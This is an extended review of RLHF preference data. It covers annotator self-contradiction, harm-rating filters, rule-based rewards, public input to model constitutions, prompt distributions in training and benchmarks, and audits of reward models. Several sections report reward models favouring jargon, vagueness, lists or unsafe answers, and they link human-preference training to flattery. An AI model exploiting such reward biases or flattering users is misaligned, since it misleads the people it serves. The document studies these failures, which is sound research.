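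To see how often annotators contradict themselves, the researchers looked for repeated items in PRISM, the dataset of individual feedback on chatbots. They found 683 pairs of near-identical prompts that the same person had scored, and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of them (19.9%). But in 71 of those 136 pairs, the chatbot's answers, or in one case the prompts, differed, so a different score could be reasonable. When the researchers required the same prompt, answer and model, 44 cases remained, with an average difference of 35 points.

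Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion about the task and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. In one case, an annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers reason that no preference about such a greeting could explain those scores. However, the annotator may have scored the greeting relative to the other answers on the screen, which may have been better or worse each time.

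The classification relies heavily on the researchers' judgement. They treated a contradiction about a greeting as a non-attitude because they could not imagine a preference about greetings, so their finding that all 18 contradictions about generic content were non-attitudes adds little. They also started from cases where the scores differed, so the 44 cases are examples of self-contradiction but don't show how common it is.

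### Two wordings of one request

For the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children). A language model wrote the prompts at eleven levels of harm, and the researchers chose mostly borderline ones. They told participants to place each prompt between the two extremes according to their own values.

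No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs with similar meanings and found seven, three of which they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of two equivalent prompts were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown.

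The three pairs tell rather different stories:

| Pair | Average rating of each prompt | Annotators more than 30 points apart |
|---|---:|---:|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Many people changed their ratings for the question about apps, but the changes cancelled out, which looks like random error. The reactor prompts show a shared shift of 15 points. The wording may have biased people, or they may have noticed a real difference, since the first prompt sounds like sabotage and the second like reckless engineering. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that independent checks would strengthen the result.

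In the other four pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to seem more harmful, for instance because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. In 7.9% of cases, annotators instead rated the other prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points. These reversals are harder to dismiss than different ratings for two similar requests, but they were fairly rare.

### What a consistency filter removes

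Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points. Their appendix supports smaller effects. The 13.2-point shift is the gap in average ratings between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

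The figure for reversed verdicts has a similar problem. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the rating was above 50. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure may come from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts (18.7%), but the paper does not explain it. PluriHarms also contains unusually many borderline prompts, so the same filter would probably reverse fewer verdicts on ordinary data.

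Annotators whom Ghafouri and colleagues classed as consistent rated prompts as more harmful than the others did, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency, and that treating all annotators equally gives too much weight to unstable, permissive judgements.

That conclusion depends on how they measured inconsistency. For this analysis, they sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and looked at how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, rather than across repeated or reworded prompts. They divided that variance by the variance of equally large random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 0 means that the person rated everything in a theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference.

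But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Suppose two people each rate ten prompts, five of them about child safety. The first person gives 80 to all five of those and 20 to the rest, for a ratio of 0. The second gives 80 only to the two most dangerous child safety prompts and 20 to the other eight, for a ratio of about 1.7. Even if both would give the same ratings a week later, the measure would class the first as consistent and the second as inconsistent, and a filter based on it would remove the second, more lenient person.

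Such a filter may therefore remove a real minority view. Li and colleagues asked participants to apply their own values, and someone who finds only the worst requests harmful has followed that instruction. Under Coyne's distinction, removing that person is quality control if annotators are meant to extend the developer's cautious policy, but sampling bias if they are meant to show what the public thinks.

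Checking the demographics of the remaining annotators would probably not expose the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted their measure of inconsistency. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and people with more education gave lower harm ratings, while people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones. But these and other traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. A filter could therefore remove most of the lenient annotators and leave a panel with a similar mix of ages and backgrounds.

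Repeating some questions would provide a fairer test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators 5–8% of their items again, ideally in a later session. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. A developer could then remove people who contradict themselves and keep those who consistently hold an unusual opinion. However, someone who is torn over a hard case may answer differently the second time, so filtering would make opinion on that case look more settled than it is. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered data, and they describe the effect of doing so as an open question.

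### Whether stress changes what annotators reward

A person's judgement may also drift over a working day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesizes that sustained stress or repeated exposure to distressing material makes annotators prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

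The argument's arithmetic is sound. If annotators make 20% of their judgements under stress, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points, a small shift that reinforcement learning could amplify. Adding annotators who work under the same conditions would not reduce the shift. Shared conditions would also make it harder to measure, because with a correlation of 0.1 within teams of 200, a thousand annotators provide as much independent information as 48.

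These inputs are all illustrative. The evidence that the work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Their most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content, but testing it requires records that only developers and their vendors have.

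They propose an audit that measures comforting language in models' answers to 200 prompts, and a pilot on three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B to check whether the measurements are reliable. They do not test the hypothesis, and the pilot could not show that stress caused anything. GPT-4o, not people, judged the new comparisons used to train one of those versions, so any comforting style that appeared at that stage might come from GPT-4o. A developer could test the hypothesis much more directly by randomly varying breaks and the share of distressing prompts, then giving every annotator the same comparisons at the end of a shift.

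### Written principles as instructions to a model

A developer can avoid fatigue, and some effects of screen layout, by giving its instructions to a language model instead of human annotators. The instructions then matter even more, because the model applies them to every answer. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI describe one such system in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They explain that annotators given incomplete instructions rely on their own habits. In one project, when ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some annotators preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people in other countries.

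The annotators probably meant well and chose what would have helped someone near them. If the developer noticed the problem only later, it would have to rewrite the instructions and pay people to relabel the data. Mu and colleagues do not report how many annotators did this or whether a trained model learned to do the same, so the case only illustrates the risk.

Their alternative breaks the policy into small statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "it contains a brief apology" or "it sounds judgemental". A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The researchers specify which statements should hold for each kind of request, combine the estimates into a score, and add the score to the reward from an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness. They can change the policy by editing the rules and running the grader again.

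Mu and colleagues trained one model with rules and another on human safety labels, then scored both on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and not refusing harmless requests. The first scored 97.1 and the second 91.7, mainly because the second refused too many harmless requests. OpenAI's policy defined the right answers in the test, so the scores show that the rules conveyed that policy more accurately than the labels had. They are not evidence that the policy was better than what the annotators would have chosen. A rule that rewards mentioning a helpline would also repeat the hotline mistake unless its author thought about users abroad.

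### Public input and the final decision

If principles take over the annotators' role, who writes them matters as much as who the annotators were. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants proposed statements online and voted on one another's. The organisers turned widely supported statements into a constitution, a list of principles for AI feedback. Anthropic trained one model on this constitution and a comparable model on Anthropic's own.

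About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias on a test of stereotypes in nine social categories, such as age and disability. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, people found them about equally helpful and harmless, and they gave similar answers to political survey questions. This is one of the few studies that changed who wrote the principles and then trained models to see the effect. It cannot show which principles reduced the bias, because the constitutions also differed in wording and length.

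The organisers still made many decisions. They chose whom to invite, supplied the first statements, removed some contributions, merged similar ones, and reworded them as instructions a model could apply. Statements that divided the participants did not become principles, so the process identified common ground and left the most contested questions unanswered. Anthropic chose not to adopt the public constitution as a whole for Claude, but in 2024 it added a principle on disability rights from the project.

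OpenAI used a survey, published in August 2025 as *Collective alignment*, to revise its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to prompts on which opinions were likely to differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI found that their preferences mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they differed, it drafted amendments, then adopted some and postponed or rejected others. It published no comparison of models trained before and after the amendments, so the effect on ChatGPT's behaviour is unknown.

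High agreement with the Model Spec is encouraging but limited evidence of public support. Participants could choose only among answers that a model had written. OpenAI also used its own models to judge which answers fit the Model Spec, and another reading of the document could have changed the level of agreement.

In Coyne's terms, participants in both projects provided evidence of what people think but had no authority, because neither company had agreed to be bound by the result. Employees still write the main documents. OpenAI's staff maintain the Model Spec. Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026, and its main author was Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company. Anthropic consulted outside experts and asked earlier Claude models for comments, but it decided which suggestions to accept.

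## Whose prompts are trained and tested on

Annotators and model graders apply a developer's principles only to the prompts they receive. For example, a constitution's rule about legal questions will have little effect on training if hardly any prompts are about law. The mix of prompts, or prompt distribution, therefore shapes a model independently of who judges its answers.

### Why common requests outweigh rare ones

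RLHF raises the average reward over the training prompts. If 10 prompts in 1,000 are about tax, the answers about tax get 1% of the weight in that average, however much is at stake for the people who asked.

Suppose a model adds background explanation to every answer. This pleases people who want to understand the subject, raising the reward for answers to them by 1, but annoys people who only want the answer, lowering the reward for answers to them by 2. If people who want to understand send a share p of the prompts, the average reward changes by p − 2(1 − p), which is zero when p is two-thirds. Even if everyone's opinion of each answer stays the same, training strengthens the habit when p is 80% (0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4) and suppresses it when p is 60% (0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2).

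The example assumes that the model cannot distinguish people who want an explanation from those who don't. If it could, it would explain to some and be brief with others, and the mix would hardly matter. The same is true of the ideal RLHF solution, because the probability of each answer depends only on the rewards for answers to the same prompt. Real models fall short of this ideal because they use one set of parameters for every prompt and train for a limited time.

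Suppose that, in the same 60% mix, the model recognises half of the people who want only the answer, perhaps because they write "briefly". Out of 100 people, it can be brief with those 20. Of the other 80, 60 gain 1 each from an explanation and 20 lose 2 each, so explaining to all 80 now raises the total by 20. Partial adaptation helps the people the model recognises but, oddly, it also makes explaining to everyone else worthwhile overall, even though 20 of them don't want it.

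Models adapt to explicit requests. InstructGPT, for instance, produced less toxic output when prompted to be respectful. But behavior learned from some prompts also carries over to others. Anthropic's early assistant stayed evasive after an objectionable request had passed, and training on customers' prompts lowered InstructGPT's reading-comprehension scores. Current models probably separate kinds of request better than these older ones, though developers publish little evidence of how much better.

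In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) published a million conversations between the public and OpenAI's models and found that people's prompts were often not explicit. One prompt was "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". Its author might want a price, a list of checks or a warning, and even a perfect reader could not tell which from the prompt alone. The model has to guess, and its training favours the kind of guess that earned the most reward on similar prompts.

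The reward model also learns mostly from common requests, so it may score responses to unusual requests inaccurately. Even a language model that adapts well to each prompt would then be adapting to inaccurate scores.

### What people ask

The best public account of current requests is OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro) between May 2024 and June 2025. By the end of that period, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, and writing and seeking information about 24% each. Only 4.2% of messages over the whole period were about programming. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

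ChatGPT's users also changed. In the first months after its launch in November 2022, about 80% of active users with typically masculine or feminine names had masculine ones. By June 2025 the figure was 48%. Use grew fastest in low- and middle-income countries. A developer that still trained on prompts from 2022 would be training on requests from a rather different population.

LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is a public log of conversations from a free website where people tried out 25 models. Most visitors were hobbyists and researchers, and most questions were about coding and software. Some clusters of prompts contained many copies of one template, probably sent by scripts.

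WildChat's users reached its free chatbot through Hugging Face, a site for machine-learning developers, or through links on Reddit. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 61.9% asked for creative writing or help with writing and only 6.7% opened with a request for code, although Zhao and colleagues thought that recruiting users this way might produce many coding questions. Some of these writing requests reflect unusual hobbies. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, shows a distinct cluster of WildChat users asking for prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

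English is also less common in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M than in InstructGPT's data, where it makes up 96% or more. It accounts for 53% of the turns in WildChat, followed by Chinese (13%) and Russian (12%), and for 78% of the turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

These shares count messages or conversations, so heavy users have more influence than light ones. Among ChatGPT users who gave their age, people aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages. In WildChat, one prompt designed to make the chatbot write pornography appeared 3,903 times but came from 211 users. A developer can limit how many prompts it uses from each person, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but it then has to decide whether someone who relies on the model every day should count for more than someone who tried it once.

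### Test sets with a different mix

In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) examined the prompts in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two test sets that researchers often use to compare chatbots. AlpacaEval combines prompts from several research datasets, and Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on models' answers.

| Source | Share about coding | Most common kind of request |
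|---|---:|---|
| ChatGPT consumer plans | 4.2% | Practical guidance |
| WildChat | 6.7% | Creative writing and help with writing |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Most | Coding and software |
| AlpacaEval | 6% | Seeking information |
| Arena-Hard | Over 57% | Coding and debugging |

(The sources define their categories differently, so small gaps mean little.)

The mix of prompts can decide which model wins. Suppose judges prefer model A to model B in 60% of comparisons on coding and 45% of all others. With Arena-Hard's share of coding, A's win rate is about 54%. With ChatGPT's share, it is about 46%, so B wins. A developer selling a coding assistant might reasonably want the first figure, but it doesn't represent how most people use ChatGPT.

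AlpacaEval has close to ChatGPT's share of coding prompts, but it still represents real use poorly. It contains questions as simple as what the capital of Australia is and more than 20 requests for recipes. Real prompts can be much more demanding, so Lin and colleagues built a test called WildBench from WildChat conversations. They kept the mix of topics close to the original, but removed conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than five turns, along with tasks that three language models all rated as easy. Nearly half of WildChat's turns are in languages other than English, so a model could get worse for all of those users without its WildBench score falling.

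Selecting difficult prompts also makes the gap between two models look larger. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to score prompts by how well they would test a model. On 50 of the highest-scoring prompts, users preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's in 52% of cases, compared with 22% on 50 of the lowest-scoring. The samples are small, but the direction makes sense because both models can answer easy questions. Hard prompts therefore help rank models, but a win rate on them exaggerates the difference an ordinary user would notice.

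Coding tests have the same problem. According to *Trace2Eval* (2026), debugging accounts for 62.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software problems, but only 14.2% of real coding requests. *RealSWE* (2026) compared 718 requests that people had typed with 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and a related test. It classed 88% of the real requests as sparse, such as "Server crashes on empty input, fix it," but only 7% of the test problems. The other test problems often included steps to reproduce the fault or details of the user's system, so the tests probably overstate how well a model can guess what people want.

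*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) attributes part of the mismatch to convenience, since a program can easily score code. Collecting prompts from real users doesn't remove the mismatch, because somebody still chooses which prompts to keep and how to score the responses. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that WildBench includes earlier turns of a conversation but grades only a single reply. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a model that misunderstood a vague request would recover when the user objected.

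### Whose conversations a developer can use

A real prompt normally enters a training set only if its author permits this, or at least does not object. WildChat asked people to accept an agreement and then confirm that their conversations could be published. LMSYS-Chat-1M relied on its website's terms of use. Neither required an account, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people with something to hide. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat, compared with 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people chose to share online.

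A default setting largely determines whose ChatGPT prompts OpenAI uses. In September 2026, Cox reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI pays contractors to rate answers to real users' prompts. According to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, which relays the settings from Cox's report, the option that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and off for Enterprise, Business and Edu. Turning it off does not affect past conversations.

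Private individuals' requests are probably over-represented among the conversations OpenAI can use, and those of companies, universities and their staff under-represented, though neither report says so. If organisations' plans carried one message for every four on consumer plans, and all of the organisations' messages were for work, then work would account for about 42% of all messages but only 27% of those available by default. OpenAI does not publish the figures needed to replace these assumptions.

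People who turn the setting off may also differ from those who leave it on. A lawyer with a confidential case or a patient with an embarrassing illness has more reason to turn it off than somebody planning a holiday. Chatterji and colleagues could not test this because they excluded everyone who had opted out of training. They also excluded users on organisations' plans, people who were not logged in and anyone who gave an age under 18. Their sample probably represents the conversations OpenAI can train on better than it represents everything people ask.

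OpenAI can fill gaps in the available conversations with commissioned or synthetic examples, or give rare requests extra weight in training. But the company or its vendors then decide what an accountant or a teacher would ask, much as InstructGPT's contractors did when they invented prompts.

### Measuring the effect of prompts

In *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers tried to separate the effect of prompts from the effects of other choices. The name stands for annotations, instructions and response pairs, where "instructions" means prompts. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 14,000 comparisons, changed one part of the dataset at a time, and averaged the model's scores on five tests, each converted to a scale of 100:

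| Change to the data | Change in average score |
|---|---:|
| Score each answer alone instead of comparing two | +1.78 |
| Pair good answers that differ moderately, one of them from the model in training | +2.46 |
| Keep prompts on which different models' answers score alike | +1.07 |

Together the changes raised the average from 40.37 to 45.68. The annotator was a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, and the researchers checked their main findings with another model, Qwen2.5-72B. The gain from scoring answers alone therefore doesn't show how people should give their judgements.

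To select prompts, He and colleagues had five models answer each one and kept the prompts whose answers received similar scores. They would keep a prompt whose answers scored 7, 8, 8, 7 and 8, but drop one whose answers scored 2, 9, 8, 3 and 9. They argue that small differences between answers teach a model finer distinctions. The rule doesn't depend on who wrote a prompt or what it is about, but it could still change the mix of prompts. If scores vary more in Swahili than in English, it would remove a larger share of the Swahili prompts.

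The gain of +1.07 from choosing prompts was measured after the other two improvements were in place, and a different order might have divided the total differently. Nearly all of the gain came from the three tests graded by a model judge. Arena-Hard, which is heavy on coding, rose by 2.1 points, while LiveBench, which has checkable answers, fell by 0.1.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether a model applies what it learns only to the relevant prompts. Training on conversations with several turns raised the second-turn score on MT-Bench, a short test of conversation, by 0.7 but did not help on single-turn tests, so the benefit was limited to prompts that resembled the training data. This is a single, small result, and it concerns the format of a conversation, which a model can recognise much more easily than what the person writing it wants.

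Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on WildChat and compared it with Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on ShareGPT conversations. Their model won 31% of comparisons, tied 49% and lost 20%. It did well at role-play and coding but less well at extracting information from text. Its strength at role-play fits WildChat's large share of creative writing. The two datasets differed in their answers as well as their prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompts. A cleaner experiment would draw two mixes of prompts from one log, have the same models answer them and the same annotators judge the answers, and then train a model on each mix.

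### Authors, customers and everyone else

Even a perfectly representative set of prompts would represent only the people who write prompts. Suppose a property-management company builds a chatbot into its software, and a landlord asks it for a letter refusing to return a tenant's deposit. The landlord wants a persuasive letter. The company, which is the model developer's customer, wants landlords to keep subscribing and does not want to be sued. The tenant wants an accurate account of the law but has no part in the conversation.

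When a landlord asks a model for a letter that affects a tenant, an annotator who judges how well the letter serves the person asking will favour the landlord. More prompts from landlords would make the model better at writing these letters. Prompts from tenants would teach it to help tenants who ask for help, but not necessarily to treat tenants fairly when a landlord asks. For the tenant's interests to count in that case, the developer has to say so in the labelling instructions or the written principles.

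The data can also leave out companies that build products on these models. On ChatGPT's consumer plans, the person who writes the prompt is usually also the customer, so those conversations probably contain few conflicts between what a company wants and what its product's users need. InstructGPT's training left out prompts from customers' live products, so its annotators had little practice at deciding what a model should do in such conflicts.

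## Audits of preference data and reward models

Developers rarely publish their labelling instructions or retrain a model to test the effect of different annotators or prompts. Outsiders can still infer what training rewarded from public records of annotators' choices or from a finished reward model. These audits cover far more data than the experiments described so far, but the data combines the effects of annotators, instructions and prompts, which makes them hard to separate.

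### Working backwards from choices and rewards

An auditor of preference data looks for features that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. For each pair, the auditor records how the two answers differ, for instance by 80 words and one bulleted list. A logistic regression then predicts the choice from those differences:

log-odds of choosing A = α + β × (difference in the feature) + γ × (difference in length)

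A positive β means that, among pairs with the same difference in length, annotators tended to choose the answer with more of the feature, though not necessarily because of the feature. If annotators care only about accuracy, and the longer answer is more accurate in 60 pairs out of 100, they will choose the longer answer 60% of the time. Adding accuracy to the regression would reveal this, but only if the auditor thought to include it and could measure it.

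An auditor can run experiments on a reward model. For example, the auditor can pad an answer about sleep with redundant phrases, leave its advice unchanged, and score both versions. If nothing else has changed, length caused any difference in reward. A regression on past choices can't establish such a cause inside the reward model. The experiment doesn't explain how training produced this effect.

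Audits of preference data and reward models cannot distinguish an annotator's bias from a developer's intention. If answers with headings arechosen more often and get higher rewards, the annotators may like headings, or they may have been following instructions to reward clear organisation. The choices and rewards would look the same in both cases, so the auditor also needs to read the labelling instructions or run an experiment that changes them.

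### What annotators chose in seven datasets

Early audits tested features that researchers already suspected of influencing annotators. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that answer length was correlated with annotators' choices, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) linked training on human preferences to flattery.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used a program to find the features. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, reduced these differences to 32 features per dataset, about four of them active in a typical pair. GPT-5 described each feature in a phrase such as "uses emojis", based on five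 pairs in which the feature was strong. The researchers kept a description only if another model, applying it to new pairs, roughly reproduced the feature. They then ran the regression above on each feature.

The table gives some results for five of the seven datasets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Arena contains votes from Chatbot Arena. A change of +19 points means that, in otherwise balanced pairs, the answer with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of the time and the other wins about 40.5%.

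| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---:|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
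| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmentally friendly options | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Some of these datasets record opposite preferences. Refusing a dangerous request makes an answer more likely to be preferred in HH-RLHF but much less likely on Arena. Jokes do well on Reddit and Arena but badly in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters like an informal tone, but in PRISM it has the largest negative effect of any feature compared. Developers often train one reward model on several datasets. If they combine these, how the model scores refusals will depend partly on how many comparisons come from each source.

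Anthropic's crowdworkers and Arena's visitors may disagree about refusals because they were given different tasks, rather than because they have different values. In part of HH-RLHF, the crowdworkers marked the more harmful of two answers, and the dataset counts the other as preferred. Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, and someone who has asked for a sexual story will probably vote against a model that refused to write it.

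The regression result on environmentally friendly options probably reflects annotators penalising digressions rather than hostility to environmentalism. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons and found that the answers had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. In addition, 75% of the dataset's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject itself, including in answers to people who ask about it.

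Averages also hide disagreement among annotators. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers an answer's win rate by 48 points, the largest formatting effect Movva and colleagues mention, but they estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

The named features capture only part of what annotators respond to. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they predicted choices with an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same data. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings don't reliably indicate correctness. No audit can detect a preference about a feature that never differs between the answers in a pair. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the answers they compared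 differed in different ways. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from one model told to express diverse values, and they differ more in content.

In one case, Movva and colleagues tested for causation as well as correlation. They trained a reward model on Arena's votes and asked it to pick the safe answer out of four. It did so 8.9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the votes in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on mathematics or following instructions. Since only those votes changed, they must have caused much of the unsafe behaviour.

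### Recovering the annotators' rules

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, express the patterns in preference data as written rules. A language model reads each comparison and proposes rules that would explain the annotator's choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program merges near-duplicates, and the model then applies each remaining rule to the data to measure how often the rule favors the answer the annotator chose.

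To look for biases, the researchers generated 400 candidate rules from 1,000 comparisons, selected the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons. Choosing the "overly lengthy" answer matched 57% of the relevant choices on Arena and 58% in PRISM, but only 52% in AlpacaEval. Choosing the answer with a numbered list matched more, with 62% on Arena, 72% in PRISM and 73% in AlpacaEval, though this rule applied to fewer comparisons. Choosing the vaguer answer matched only 26% to 27% on Arena and in PRISM, so annotators there usually preferred the more specific answer.

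The rule that puts neutrality before information matched 58% of choices in PRISM and 41% in Arena. This fits Movva and colleagues' finding, reached by a quite different method, that PRISM's annotators like a neutral tone. However, Movva and colleagues report that recovering rules this way missed Arena's preference for unsafe answers, a serious omission for an audit.

Findeis and colleagues also examined two groups of PRISM annotators, born in different regions, who had ranked particular models unusually high or low. Rules inferred from 30 choices by one group favoured concise answers, while rules inferred from 80 choices by the other often favoured detail. The samples are far too small to characterise the regions, but they show how a weak overall preference for length could hide strong preferences in both directions. The researchers stress that several sets of rules may fit the same choices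 equally well, and that a good fit doesn't prove the annotators followed those rules.

### Changing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran the rewriting experiment on four open reward models, testing length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness with 100 questions each. In the flattering version of an answer about exercise, the user is "absolutely right to ask" and the question is insightful. In the jargon version, exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

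GPT-4o wrote the versions, and any text it rewrites may pick up its habits. To control for this, the researchers had it rewrite each answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and they compared the two rewrites. Three people also judged each pair.

The reward models scored the answer with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people chose it. They scored the longer answer higher in 60.1%. They favoured jargon and vagueness much more often than people did, and disagreed with the majority of the three judges on more than half of those pairs. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models favoured it slightly less often.

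To find the source, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one answer contained a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They conclude that reward models magnify slight imbalances in their training data.

Part of that apparent magnification comes from recording which answer scored higher but not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to an extra reward of about 0.18. A reward model that had learned exactly this difference would score the answer with jargon higher in every pair that differed only in jargon, giving a rate of 100% even though the model had not exaggerated the preference. Reinforcement learning could still amplify this slight preference.

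The direction of the preferences is stronger evidence that something went wrong. Averaged over the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to favour it (+0.36). However, the people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the people whose choices had trained the reward models, so some of the gap may reflect a difference between the two groups.

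The researchers tried to fix this by adding training comparisons in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to include the unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the models hadn't been overvaluing either. General accuracy hardly changed. A developer that penalises every feature with a bad reputation can therefore move a reward model further from what people want.

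### What the reward model inherits

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, so some of its preferences may come from that model rather than from annotators. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this by having reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma had given its highest scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

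The pattern held on average across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than models built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The difference was moderate, and even the Llama models' ten top-scoring words included more about relationships (3.7 on average) than about achievement (2.3).

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings, so annotators' choices could not explain any difference between the two. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training on 77,000 comparisons, and then levelled off. In other runs, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the gap. Even after 100,000, a gap remained between a third model family, Qwen, and the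 other two. A gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though those researchers used a method designed to preserve features of the base model.

The inherited difference may still partly reflect annotators' influence, because the starting models were instruction-tuned versions that Google and Meta had already trained to answer requests. But versions of the same models that had only been pretrained also showed this difference in the probabilities they gave to the words, so at least some of it comes from pretraining.

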